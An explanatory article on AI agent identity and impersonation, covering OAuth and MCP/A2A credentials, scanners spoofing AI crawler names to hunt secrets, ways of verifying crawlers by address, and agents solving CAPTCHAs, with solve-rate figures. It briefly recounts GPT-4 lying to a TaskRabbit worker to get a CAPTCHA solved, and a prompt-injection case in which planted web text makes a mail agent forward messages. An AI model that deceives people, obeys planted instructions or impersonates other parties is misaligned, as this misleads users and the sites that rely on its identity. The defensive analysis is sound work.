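# Agent impersonation, spoofed credentials and counterfeit agent identities

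## What an agent's identity is and how it can be false

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation. Agents browse websites, call other software, use people's accounts and hand work to other agents. Each time, someone has to decide whether the agent is what it appears to be. Impersonation means causing someone to attribute an action or message to the wrong party.

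An online shop might admit a well-known AI assistant, because the assistant's users buy things, but block programs that copy its prices. Suppose it receives a request for its price list with the assistant's name in the user agent string. The requesting software can write anything in that line, so the shop can't tell from the name whether the assistant sent the request. It risks giving its prices to a competitor's scraper if it allows the request, and losing a sale if it refuses.

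### The parties

The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, in this example a customer who has asked the assistant to find a cheap kettle. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent's software. A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents, such as a currency converter or a way to pay. The relying party is the website, service or agent that must decide whether to trust a claimed identity, here the shop.

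One company may hold several of these roles. A bank that runs an agent for its own business is both principal and operator. An agent becomes a relying party whenever it picks a tool server or takes a task from another agent, and it then faces the same problem as the shop.

The roles are also why "who sent this?" has more than one true answer. The shop may want to know which company runs the software, so it can complain, or which customer is behind the request, so it can charge them. Proof of the company's identity does not establish the customer's, or vice versa.

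### Identifier, credential, authentication, authorisation

An identifier is a name, such as an account number or the assistant's name in the shop's request. On its own, it is not evidence of anything. For example, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard through which agents connect to tools and data. Client software can put its name and version into every request, and the server can do the same in every reply. MCP's *Overview* (2026) describes both fields as self-reported and unverified, suitable for display, logging and debugging, and advises developers not to rely on them for security decisions.

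A credential is anything presented to prove an identity or a right, such as a password, token, key or certificate. Authentication is the process by which the relying party tests a credential and concludes whose it is. Authorisation is the separate decision about what the identified party may do. The shop could authenticate the assistant correctly and still wrongly let it cancel a stranger's order.

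The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also keeps these apart, but much remains unsettled. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry what information an agent's identity must contain, whether that information should be fixed or change with the task, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is for super intelligence, the page's term for AI), summarizes the comments and invites more, but has no finished guidance yet. The project starts with agents inside enterprises and leaves external agents from untrusted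 sources, the kind a shop encounters, for later.

### What a credential proves

The most common credential for software is the bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. The holder "can simply present it as is", according to *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the concept paper's authors, explains that bearer tokens and static API keys (fixed strings that a service issues to programs) do not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains one can use it. A relying party that accepts a bearer token is assuming that nobody has copied it.

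Public-key signatures let a relying party verify a message without holding a secret that could leak from its own systems. The sender has two mathematically linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. It uses the secret key to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the matching secret key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since, but cannot work out the secret key or sign anything new. Somebody still has to vouch that the public key belongs to the company whose name is on it, and the signature on an old message remains valid if someone sends that message again.

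Proof of possession requires a caller to present a token and show that it controls a secret key. Someone who copies only the token cannot produce the required signature. NIST describes one such scheme, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), as a way to mitigate many token thefts, though a thief who also takes the key will pass the check. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, has bots and agents sign their web requests so that a site such as an online shop can check the signatures.

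### How a user lends an account to an agent

Agents often obtain tokens through OAuth, the common standard by which a user lets one program use an account held at another service without sharing the password. Suppose a user wants an assistant to read her calendar. Besides the assistant and the calendar service there is an authorisation server, which logs people in and issues tokens; the calendar company may run it itself. The sequence, as the Model Context Protocol sets it out for agents, goes like this:

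1. The assistant asks the calendar service for her appointments. It has no token, and the service refuses.
2. The assistant opens her browser at the authorisation server's page. It passes along its own client identifier, the permissions it wants, and a scrambled form of a random secret that it has just generated.
3. She logs in and sees a consent screen, which shows the program's name and the permissions. She approves.
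4. The authorisation server sends her browser back to the assistant with an authorisation code.
5. The assistant presents the code together with the unscrambled secret. The server scrambles the secret again and compares the result with what it received in step 2, so a thief who catches only the code on its way cannot redeem it.
6. The server issues an access token, and often a refresh token as well. The assistant repeats its original request with the access token, and the calendar service answers.

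An access token usually expires soon. The refresh token is long-lived and lets the assistant obtain new access tokens without asking her again, so it is more valuable to a thief.

The assistant never received the user's password, which is the purpose of the design. The authorisation server checked the user's identity through her login, but it may have very little information about the assistant, depending on how the assistant registered its client identifier. According to an earlier version of the Model Context Protocol (2025), the access token then identifies the user personally and lets the client act on her behalf. If the token is a plain bearer token, the calendar service cannot distinguish the assistant from anyone else who has a copy.

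### MCP and A2A

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host application, such as a chat program, that runs one client for each tool server. The servers may be on the user's machine or across the internet. The host keeps the full conversation, handles consent and controls which connections to allow. When MCP's maintainers announced the current version in July, they reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). For protected servers reached over the web, MCP uses OAuth. The tool server takes the place of the calendar service above, and each server must reject tokens issued for any other server. However, authorisation is optional in MCP, and servers on the user's machine normally take their credentials from that machine's settings instead of using OAuth.

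Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, is a standard that lets agents find one another and delegate tasks. A client agent formulates a task and sends it to a remote agent, which does the work and returns the result (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026, *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*). The client agent learns what the remote agent can do by reading its agent card, a machine-readable file that lists its name, maker, skills and address. An agent that chooses other agents and delegates to them in this way is called an orchestrator.

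Sources differ on how A2A agents prove their identity. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) describes OAuth with bearer tokens and short-lived signed tokens, drawing on the literature rather than its own tests. *How AI Agents Get Impersonated (and How to Stop It)*, by Zitadel, a company that sells identity software, says version 1.0 of the standard specifies how an agent advertises the credentials it accepts but leaves the system's builder to verify callers and decide what they may do. Both accounts can be correct if careful builders add OAuth but an orchestrator can't assume it is there.

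### Impersonation as a feature, and delegation

Identity engineers also use "impersonation" in a narrow sense that involves no wrongdoing. In RFC 8693, Jones and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which service A must call service C on behalf of user B. If A receives a token that identifies only B, then A "is indistinguishable from B" within the rights the token grants, and as far as C can determine, it is dealing with B. They call this impersonation. It is permitted, and the issuer can restrict it in scope or time, or even to a single use.

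The alternative is delegation, in which A keeps its own identity and C can see that A is acting for B. Delegation usually relies on a composite token, which identifies both the person whose rights are in use and, in the "act" claim, the party using them. The authorisation server decides whether to issue such a token.

For an agent, the difference between impersonation and delegation matters mostly when something goes wrong. If an assistant sends an unwise email under an impersonation token, the mail service's log contains only the user's name. Under delegation, the log also contains the assistant's name, so an investigator can see that the assistant was involved.

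Some cases fit both the narrow and the wide sense of impersonation, but others fit only one. The narrow sense, from RFC 8693, depends on what a token shows, while the wide sense depends on whether somebody ends up wrong about who is responsible. A company's server that uses an impersonation token to fetch a customer's records at her request need not mislead anyone. The scraper at the shop misleads the shop without using a token.

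### Sorting the attacks by what is false

| What is false | How the attack works | The check that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The stated name | A scraper gives the name of a well-known assistant | The site accepts a name without a credential |
| The resemblance to a trusted name | Someone registers a tool server under a name one letter away from a popular one (typosquatting) | The person or agent choosing does not compare the name with the one intended |
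| The self-description | An agent's card lists skills or a maker that the agent does not have | The orchestrator treats a description as a fact |
| The circumstances of the consent | A user approves a malicious program on a genuine consent screen (consent phishing) | The user misjudges who is asking, or why |
| The holder of the credential | A thief uses a copied token | The service tests the token and not the party presenting it |
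| The freshness or origin of the proof | An attacker presents an old proof again (replay), or gets the genuine party to make a new one and passes it on (relay) | The relying party does not tie the proof to this moment and this connection |
| The appearance of being human | An agent passes as a person | The site takes humanlike behaviour as evidence of a human |

Anbiaee and colleagues instead group threats by whether they damage the system's authentication and access control, its supply chain, or its operation. That suits an engineer who is deciding what to harden. Sorting threats by what is false makes it easier to see which remedies would not help. In consent phishing, the screen, the login and the resulting token are all genuine, so a stronger token format does not protect a user who approves the wrong program. Likewise, a typosquatter may hold a valid certificate for the misspelt name.

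A real incident can involve several rows. For example, the owner of a lookalike tool server might collect a token from an agent and then use it at a mail service. The agent is wrong about the server's name, and the mail service is wrong about who holds the token. Correcting either mistake would stop the attack.

The last row, an agent that passes as human, fits the definition least well because the agent need not use any particular person's name. The site misidentifies only the kind of visitor, though it still attributes a program's actions to a person.

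### Three hard cases

Prompt injection can hijack an agent without making its identity false. Suppose an agent with access to its user's mailbox reads a web page on which someone has planted an instruction to forward certain messages, and the agent follows it. The mail service receives a valid token from the agent entitled to use it, so it identifies the caller correctly. No identity check would have stopped the forwarding, though narrower permissions might have. Zitadel describes such an agent as "acting exactly as itself", only with more authority than its task justified, but still counts the case among six ways in which agents get impersonated. That stretches the word "impersonated" too far. Louck and colleagues list prompt injection and impersonated agents as separate threats, which is more useful.

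If the planted text is made to look like a message from the user, however, it meets the definition of impersonation, because someone has deceived the agent, here the relying party, about who wrote it. Whether a hijacking involves impersonation therefore depends on whose belief one examines. The agent may be wrong about who wrote an instruction even though the mail service is right about who sent a request.

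A firm runs five agents under one service account, which is an account that belongs to software rather than a person. One of them deletes a customer's records. The database log correctly records the account's name, but this doesn't show which agent acted. This is an accountability gap rather than impersonation, because nobody yet believes anything false. NIST attributes this kind of gap to shared credentials, and its remedy is to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. If the agents keep sharing the account and the firm's staff come to read its name as "the billing agent", any of the other four can act in the billing agent's name without forging anything.

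The problem is worse when the shared credential belongs to a person. Zitadel describes an employee's personal access token ending up in an agent's settings because that was the quickest way to get the agent working. From then on, every log entry for the agent's actions names the employee. This is impersonation in the narrow sense of RFC 8693, and anyone who uses the log to find out who did what will probably blame the wrong party, even though no attacker was involved.

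A travel company rents an agent from a software vendor and offers it to customers under its own name. The agent runs on the vendor's servers, but customers believe they are dealing with the travel company. They are right in the way that matters, because the travel company agreed to the arrangement and is responsible for what the agent does. The vendor is therefore not an impostor. The owner of a website that bans the vendor's software might still feel misled, because they wanted to know who operates the agent and were given the travel company's name.

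Permission can also end. If the contract lapses and the vendor keeps running the agent under the travel company's name, its requests may look exactly like the earlier ones, but they are now impersonation. A website can detect the change only if the travel company controls something it can withdraw, such as a signing key. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should attach to hardware, to software or to an organisation. For assigning responsibility, the use of the travel company's brand favours the organisation, even though the website interacts only with software.

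## Bots that claim to be well-known AI crawlers and agents

Anthropic's web crawler sends a user agent string containing "ClaudeBot". Any software can send any string, so a programmer can pass a scraper off as ClaudeBot by copying the real crawler's string from a server log. GreyNoise (2026), a security company that monitors scanning across the internet, found impostors whose string matched Anthropic's exactly.

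AI companies give different names to bots that do different jobs. GPTBot and ClaudeBot gather text for training, and OAI-SearchBot builds a search index. ChatGPT-User, Claude-User and Perplexity-User fetch pages while a user waits for an assistant's answer. Site owners use these names to treat the bots differently, mostly through robots.txt, a public file that lists which crawlers may read which pages. Compliance is voluntary. Owners also use the names in firewall rules and traffic reports, so a bot that copies a name can change how the site treats it.

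### What a copied name is good for

The shop from the previous section might keep an allowlist, a list of visitors it admits without further checks, and put ChatGPT-User on it because ChatGPT's users buy kettles. Any scraper that sends that name then gets in. Other sites only exempt familiar crawlers from rate limits (caps on a visitor's requests in a given time) or log their visits in less detail. GreyNoise's threat brief *At The Edge* (2026) warns that forged traffic gets the same leniency.

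A forged crawler name can also hide attackers from analysts. Almost all the forged sessions in GreyNoise's August data carried the label "Web Crawler", just as the real crawlers' sessions did, so an analyst who filters out crawlers to look for attacks would filter out these attackers too.

Some impostors use many names. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a scanner that used between 43 and 473 user agent strings in each run, mixing the names of AI crawlers with those of outdated browsers. A limit that counts requests per name may never trigger, because the requests seem to come from different kinds of visitors.

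Impostors seem to prefer the names of agents that fetch pages live. In HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025), ChatGPT-User, MistralAI-User and Perplexity-User had the highest shares of fake traffic. HUMAN speculates that sites welcome these visitors for the exposure, and that their irregular, on-demand traffic is easy to blend into.

DataDome, which sells bot detection, sent requests under a fake assistant's name to 698,214 live websites, and 79.7% neither blocked nor challenged them (PPC Land, 2026). DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) concludes that for most sites a spoofed agent string is "effectively a free pass", but the test doesn't show that the name made the difference, because a site that admits everyone will also admit a fake assistant. Measuring the name's effect would require sending the same requests without it and comparing the results. *Full bot protection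 drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in a later DataDome test, 65.3% of 21,491 sites let all ten automated test visitors through, which suggests that a false name often adds little. It is useful on sites that filter bots but make exceptions for well-known ones.

### Checking the address

A request also arrives from an internet address, which is much harder to fake than a name. Before a machine can send a web request, it has to exchange messages with the server to open a connection. If it gave someone else's address, it would not receive the server's replies.

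The large operators publish the addresses their crawlers use. Duane Forrester, a search consultant, built a check on those lists for a website he had just launched, and described it in Search Engine Journal's *81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake*. The procedure is short:

1. Read the name in the request and pick the list for that exact name. OpenAI publishes separate lists for GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot.
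2. Download the operator's current list. Its entries are usually ranges rather than single addresses; the one GreyNoise gives for Anthropic's crawler covers 1,024 consecutive addresses.
3. Test whether the connecting address falls inside a range. If it does, the request is verified.
4. If the list loaded and the address is outside every range, mark the request as spoofed.
5. If the list did not load, or a record needed for the decision is missing, mark the request as unverifiable.

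Some operators rely on reverse DNS as well as a list, or instead of one. A reverse DNS lookup finds the hostname recorded for an IP address. A real request from CCBot, the crawler of the non-profit Common Crawl, comes from an address whose reverse record names a host at commoncrawl.org. Whoever controls a block of addresses can put any name in its reverse records, so a careful site then looks up the hostname and confirms that it leads back to the same address. The scanner that hrbrmstr tracked called itself GrokBot, the crawler of Elon Musk's company xAI, but a single reverse lookup was enough to show that it ran on machines for rent in Google's cloud.

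The unverifiable category exists because a missing record is not evidence of fraud. Forrester's logs contained 20 requests claiming to come from CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, but none came from an address on the published list. His script then checked reverse DNS, which Common Crawl relies on for verification. Four addresses resolved to hosts unrelated to Common Crawl, and the script marked them as spoofed. The other sixteen had no reverse DNS record, so it marked them as unverifiable. Forrester then looked up who owned the addresses and found cheap rented hosting in several countries. He also searched Common Crawl's public index and found nothing from his site in the three latest monthly crawls. He concluded that all 20 requests were fake. The index search adds little, since those crawls may have finished before the site existed, but the ownership records and the published list support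 his conclusion.

Address checks can also reject genuine crawlers. In August 2026, Apple added 4,656 addresses to Applebot's list in a single unannounced update. PPC Land reports that a site still using its old copy was missing two thirds of the addresses, and such a site would have marked much of Apple's real traffic as spoofed. Google began updating its own lists daily instead of weekly in March 2025, partly to shorten the time in which a site's copy is wrong. An old list can also lead a site to accept the wrong traffic. If an operator gives up a rented address and somebody else rents it, a site using the old list will treat the new renter's traffic as the operator's.

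Operators may also fetch pages from addresses they have not listed. On Forrester's site, 24 of 36 requests in the name of Perplexity's crawler failed the check. He declined to call them all fake because others have documented Perplexity fetching from outside its published ranges.

Some sites check only which company's network a request comes from, which is a much weaker check. All the ChatGPT-User requests that HUMAN verified came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where anyone can rent a machine, but so did nearly all the ones it classed as fake. Some of the requests classed as fake came from just outside OpenAI's ranges. In one block, OpenAI listed the addresses ending in 208 to 239, and HUMAN recorded over 14,000 requests from the address ending in 0. However, all three of the neighbouring addresses that HUMAN gives as examples end in 0, and some logging systems replace the last part of an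 address with 0 for privacy. If HUMAN's logs did this, some of those requests were real.

A correct "verified" result shows only that a request came from OpenAI's machines, not which ChatGPT user was behind it. PPC Land notes that few AI operators cryptographically sign their requests so far, and the published address lists are still the practical check for most sites.

### Credential hunters using crawlers' names

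In August 2026 GreyNoise applied the address check to a large body of hostile traffic, after first grouping the requests by fingerprint. A fingerprint records small differences in how programs compose web requests. It identifies the software that sent a request, whatever name the request carries, but not the machine or its owner.

One group of scanners used the names of 13 AI crawlers belonging to eight companies. Six of the names, which belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, appeared on requests with a single fingerprint between July 28 and August 23. The requests under each name came from the same 824 addresses and were almost equal in volume. Crawlers run by four companies are unlikely to match this closely by chance, but a program working through a list of names would produce this pattern. Requests with the same fingerprint used more than 1,500 different user agent strings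 over 90 days, most of them for ordinary browsers. They also used two of Amazon's crawler names in even greater volume, in a form that does not match the strings Amazon documents.

GreyNoise then checked every address that had sent a forged name against the lists published by all four companies and by Amazon, and found no match. A stale or broken list is an unlikely explanation, because thousands of other ClaudeBot sessions in the same weeks came from Anthropic's published range. The 824 addresses were spread over 795 blocks of 256 addresses, so a site could not have kept the scanners out by banning a few networks.

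The scanners' requests also suggest that they were not real AI crawlers. An AI crawler collects pages so that a model can learn from them or cite them. The scanners requested environment files, in which applications keep database passwords and access tokens, as well as cloud keys, private keys and password stores. There were millions of these requests, although that count covers all traffic with the fingerprint, not only traffic that used the six names. Anthropic's real crawler, which GreyNoise measured in the same way over the same period, never requested a credential file.

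GreyNoise also notes that none of the traffic under the six forged names requested robots.txt, while the real ClaudeBot requested it more than any other file (12% of its traffic). This is weaker evidence, because many genuine bots would also fail a robots.txt test, especially over a short period. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) studied 130 self-declared bots on Duke University's websites over 40 days. In one experiment 9 of 34 bots never checked the file, and in two others 15 of 47 did not. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked it again within a week. GreyNoise itself advises judging across days because real crawlers keep a copy of the file. Kim and colleagues add that impostors may account for some of the bad behaviour in their logs, so impersonation can also damage a real crawler's reputation.

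Requests that use "Google-Extended" as their user agent can be identified as fake without checking their IP addresses. Publishers write that name in robots.txt to keep their pages out of Google's AI training, but no Google crawler sends it as a user agent, as Google's documentation states. GreyNoise counted 263,849 sessions under the name, and Forrester found four such requests on his small site. Presumably somebody built a list of names from robots.txt files, or from articles about them, without checking which ones belong to real crawlers.

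GreyNoise sees the requests that reach its sensors, not what happens on other servers. Its report contains no evidence that any site returned a file or was breached, and it does not attribute the scanning to anyone. Because a fingerprint identifies a piece of software, the 824 addresses could belong to one operator or to several people using the same tool. PPC Land also noticed that the report's headline names DeepSeek among the impersonated companies, although the published text does not list the eight companies.

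In a smaller experiment, hrbrmstr, who runs decoy servers with a colleague, filled them with files containing fake Amazon cloud keys that raise an alarm when somebody tries to use them. Over six days around the start of September 2026, six machines rented from Google's cloud collected more than fifty sets of these keys while sending forged crawler names. On August 29 one machine took seventeen sets and within ten seconds tried to run Amazon's cheapest AI model with them. Amazon refused every call because the keys had no permissions. At least some scanners that use crawlers' names therefore try to use the keys they collect. The experiment does not show that the names helped, since the decoys would have given the files to any visitor.

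Other companies have seen similar traffic. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one actor that posed as 32 AI bots and searched for credentials across 48% of affected organisations. Ahmed's *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (2026) reports that the bots it impersonated included OpenAI's and Claude's crawlers, and that its targets included private keys and cloud configuration files. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* counts over 6 million requests sent under the names of AI crawlers to scan for private files. This traffic resembles GreyNoise's cluster, so a single operator might be behind much of it, or many people might be running the same scanner.

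Bots also impersonate search engine crawlers. According to *At The Edge*, nine rented machines that identified themselves as Googlebot while requesting secrets produced about two thirds of the forged search-crawler traffic GreyNoise saw in that period. In July, GreyNoise's *At The Edge Clear* (2026) described another machine that collected configuration files under Googlebot's name and had appeared only a day before the period ended. A few machines can thus produce most of the forged traffic in a given period, and they may be gone by the following week.

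### Login attempts under an agent's name

A crawler has no reason to log in, but a personal agent may well, because it acts on its user's accounts. Attackers could therefore use an agent's name to make their login attempts look plausible.

In one week of October 2026, bots claiming to be a widely used consumer AI agent visited an online marketplace 414,210 times, according to Cequence data reported in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026). The bots were credential stuffing, which means trying stolen pairs of usernames and passwords in bulk. They made about one and a half times as many visits as genuine agents made that week across all five industries Cequence counted.

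The disguise was a reasonable choice because a marketplace that wants agents' business can't treat every agent at its sign-in page as an attacker. In another Cequence sample, of 281,627 agent visits in mid-October, about one in seven went as far as booking, buying, signing in or managing an account. The marketplace could still recognise the disguised visits because they all went to the sign-in page and returned errors, while real agents also read product pages and some of their logins succeed.

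Cequence therefore recommends judging a session by what it does and saving extra verification for risky steps such as payments and account changes. This works well against an attacker who makes hundreds of thousands of identical attempts. It would have much less evidence against someone who has a single correct password and browses a little before logging in. Good behaviour also doesn't prove that a visitor is the agent it claims to be, so the marketplace still needs a published address list or a signature from the agent's operator.

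### Why the measured rates disagree

HUMAN studied traffic that used the names of 16 AI crawlers on its customers' sites over two weeks in July 2025, and classified 5.7% of it as fake. On Forrester's site, 27 of the 33 requests that used a live assistant's name (81.8%) were fake, as were 692 of the 799 that used Googlebot's name (87%). In February 2026, DataDome's highest rate of fake requests for any AI crawler was almost 2.4%, for PerplexityBot.

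These figures could all be right, because a spoofing rate is the number of fake requests divided by the total of fake and genuine ones, so it depends partly on how much genuine traffic a site gets. Credential scanners try obscure sites as well as famous ones, because anyone might have left a password file in the wrong place. Genuine assistants visit when a user asks about something the site covers, and hardly anybody had heard of Forrester's site, which he had spent nothing to promote. If he had received 447 genuine visits, about 32 a day, along with the same 27 fakes, his rate would have been 5.7%, the same as HUMAN's. With 2,700 genuine visits, it would have been 1%.

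The table sets the counts side by side. Figures with "about" are estimates from the published totals and ratios.

| Measurement | Fake | Genuine | Share that is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAN Security, 16 AI crawlers, July 2025 | about 2 million a day | about 34 million a day | 5.7% |
| HUMAN Security, ChatGPT-User only | 2.0 million a day | 10.1 million a day | 16.5% |
| DataDome, ChatGPT-User, February 2026 | 7.9 million | about 750 million | about 1% |
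| Pogorelec, one marketplace's fakes against genuine agents in five industries | 414,210 | about 276,000 | about 60% |
| Search Engine Journal, live assistant fetches, two weeks | 27 | 6 | 81.8% |
| Search Engine Journal, Googlebot, two weeks | 692 | 107 | 87% |
| GreyNoise, Google-Extended, July and August 2026 | 263,849 | 0 | 100% |

No request that claims to come from Google-Extended is genuine, so its spoofing rate is 100% on every site, whether the site receives four of these requests or a quarter of a million.

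Averages also hide differences between names. In HUMAN's study, nearly all the fake requests used the name ChatGPT-User, about 1.99 million of them a day. Without that name, the overall rate would have been a small fraction of 5.7%. In DataDome's data, Meta's crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent, had the most fake requests, 16.4 million, but a lower rate than PerplexityBot because it also had so much genuine traffic.

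HUMAN found 16.5% of ChatGPT-User requests fake, while DataDome's figures imply about 1%, a difference that is harder to explain. Growth in genuine traffic probably accounts for part of it. AI-driven traffic nearly tripled during 2025, according to a HUMAN report summarized in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026). If genuine ChatGPT-User requests had tripled and the fakes had stayed at 2 million a day, HUMAN's rate would have fallen to about 6%, still well above the rate implied by DataDome's figures. The two companies also protect different customers and may define fakes differently. HUMAN counted requests from Azure as fake if they came from outside OpenAI's listed ranges, so any real ChatGPT-User traffic from unlisted addresses would have inflated its figure. However, the suspect traffic stayed level while verified traffic rose and fell with use. If both came from ChatGPT's users, they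 would probably have risen and fallen together.

How a study treats requests it can't classify can change its spoofing rate as much as the traffic does. Forrester's script classed four of his 20 CCBot requests as spoofed and couldn't decide on the other 16, so the rate was 20% of all requests but 100% of those decided. After investigating manually, he classed all 20 as spoofed. Studies also use different units. GreyNoise counts sessions, HUMAN counts requests and Cequence counts visits, and a single scanner may make dozens of requests in one session.

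A spoofing rate therefore applies only to a particular name, set of sites and period. It is also a poor guide to harm, and the number of fake requests and what they target are more useful to a site owner. HUMAN's customers had a far lower rate than Forrester but received about 2 million fake requests a day, many of them from scrapers. One luxury property listing drew over 54,000 fake requests on a single site.

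Most of these measurements come from companies with a commercial reason to publish alarming numbers, though that does not make the numbers false. HUMAN, DataDome, Cequence and Fastly sell protection against bots, and HUMAN uses its study to advertise that its product blocked 99.89% of the fakes. GreyNoise sells threat data, and Forrester's site belongs to a business that measures how AI systems use web content. GreyNoise's and Forrester's results are easier to check, because GreyNoise published all 824 addresses and the lists it compared them with, and Forrester printed the core of his script. HUMAN and DataDome report totals from their customers' traffic, which outsiders cannot check.

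## AI agents against CAPTCHAs and bot detection

When a request names ChatGPT-User, a website can look for the sender's IP address on OpenAI's list. Many browsing agents give no such name. They open pages in an ordinary browser, so their requests carry that browser's user agent string, and the site takes them for human visitors. To detect them, the site has to test whether a visitor is a person, which it can't do with an address list because nobody publishes a list of the addresses people use.

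Sites use puzzles, fingerprinting and behaviour monitoring to check whether a visitor is human. A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") is a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out the pictures that contain a bus. It tests whether the visitor can solve the puzzle, and an agent built on a model that reads images may well be able to.

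Fingerprinting records details of a visitor's software and hardware. The fingerprints in the previous section came from the way a program composes its requests. A site can also record screen size, fonts, the number of processor cores and the encryption options the browser offers, then compare them with those of known automation tools. An agent that runs in its user's own Chrome browser, on the user's laptop and home connection, shares most of these details with the user.

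Behavioural tests measure how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer, and which pages it visits over a session. Older bots followed a script, so their sessions looked alike. An AI agent reads each page and decides what to do next, so its path through an online shop can resemble a customer's.

Commercial products mix the three. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) explain in *Robot Visions* that Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used CAPTCHA service, gives each session a reputation based on the browser, its cookies and its history. Version 2 shows an "I'm not a robot" box, lets trusted visitors through when they tick it, and gives the rest picture puzzles. Version 3 shows visitors nothing and returns a score between 0 (probably a bot) and 1 (probably a person). The site's owner sets the passing score and may give doubtful visitors a puzzle.

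### From the GPT-4 episode to 2025

In 2023 OpenAI described a test in which GPT-4 needed a CAPTCHA solved and messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said no and claimed that a vision impairment made the images hard to see. The worker then solved the CAPTCHA.

The CAPTCHA worked as its designers intended in that a human solved it, but it could not show that this human was the visitor. Attackers had exploited the same gap for years by paying workers in "CAPTCHA farms" to solve puzzles for their bots. The difference here was that GPT-4 lied to the worker, who mistook it for a person with poor eyesight.

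In 2025 users saw agents tick "I am not a robot" boxes during ordinary errands. This took less skill than it appeared to, because these checks depend more on the browser and its history than on the click. Agents were still much worse than people at solving actual puzzles. *CaptchaMind* (2026) cites results from Open CaptchaWorld, a 2025 benchmark, on which the best agents solved only around 40%.

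### Solve rates in 2026

The newest figures come from *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which introduces 125 puzzles that require spatial understanding. In one, the player has to move a sofa around the corner of a corridor, backing up and rotating it when it jams. Everything needed is on the screen, and there is no time limit. Models worked as agents do, using screenshots, clicks and drags, and were given three versions of each puzzle to solve.

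In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used more familiar puzzles, such as adding up dice, sliding a piece into place or selecting an animal. They also trained a small open model, CaptchaAgent, to solve them. The table also includes Sivakorn and Gottlieb's results on reCAPTCHA.

| Source | Puzzles | Solver | Solved | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, November | 125 spatial puzzles, three versions each | GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 94.1% (three people) |
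| | | Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | |
| | | Gemini 4 Argon | 57.9% | |
| | | Kimi K3, the best open-weight model | 32.0% | |
| Zhang and colleagues, September | 4,000 puzzles of 20 types | CaptchaAgent | 71.7% | 94.1% (two people) |
| | | Best of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.2% | |
| Sivakorn and Gottlieb, September | 200 reCAPTCHA grids of nine separate pictures | Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.5% | not measured |
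| | 200 reCAPTCHA pictures cut into 16 squares | Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.5% | not measured |
| | 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions | Two free image-recognition models | 92.6% of sessions | not measured |

The human scores come from five people. The three who took the *TuringSpace* test were co-authors of the paper but had not helped build or review the puzzles. They averaged 33 seconds per puzzle.

*TuringSpace* probably underestimates how well the models can solve CAPTCHAs. Ding and colleagues ran them at medium reasoning effort because a person passes a CAPTCHA in about half a minute. When they repeated one version of every puzzle at the highest effort, GPT-6 Astra solved 83.2%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 29.6% at its lowest setting and 74.4% at its highest. More than half of the three strongest models' failures came from misreading the screen, and none came from clicking in the wrong place, so better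 vision would prevent many of the remaining failures.

These scores also come from models whose instructions authorised them to solve CAPTCHAs, and Gemini 4 Argon still refused repeatedly in five of its attempts. A consumer assistant that meets a CAPTCHA might stop and ask its user to solve it, even if its model could.

Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. In a test reported in *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the puzzles, which were of ten types and appeared on uncluttered pages. The same model solved 23.3% of a selection of puzzles from Open CaptchaWorld, according to the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026). The two tests used different puzzles and different software for letting the model see and click on the page.

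That software can matter more than the model's ability to interpret images. The small model that Zhang and colleagues started from solved only 11.4% of their puzzles, mainly because it rarely pressed the submit button. It averaged 56.6% on the four puzzle types that submit automatically. Training raised its overall score to about 70%. Some of the low scores in earlier benchmarks may also reflect difficulty operating web pages.

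Specialised training helps models solve CAPTCHAs, but so far the gains transfer poorly to harder types. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), a specially trained open model solved 84.2% of conventional puzzles, against 56.8% for GPT-5.4. Ding and colleagues tested the same model on their spatial puzzles, and it solved 1.6%. They then took a much smaller model, which had also scored 1.6%, and trained it on 55,000 worked solutions to puzzles from their own generator. Its score rose to 33.1%, slightly above Kimi K3's. A new type of puzzle may therefore stop protecting a site once somebody trains a model on it.

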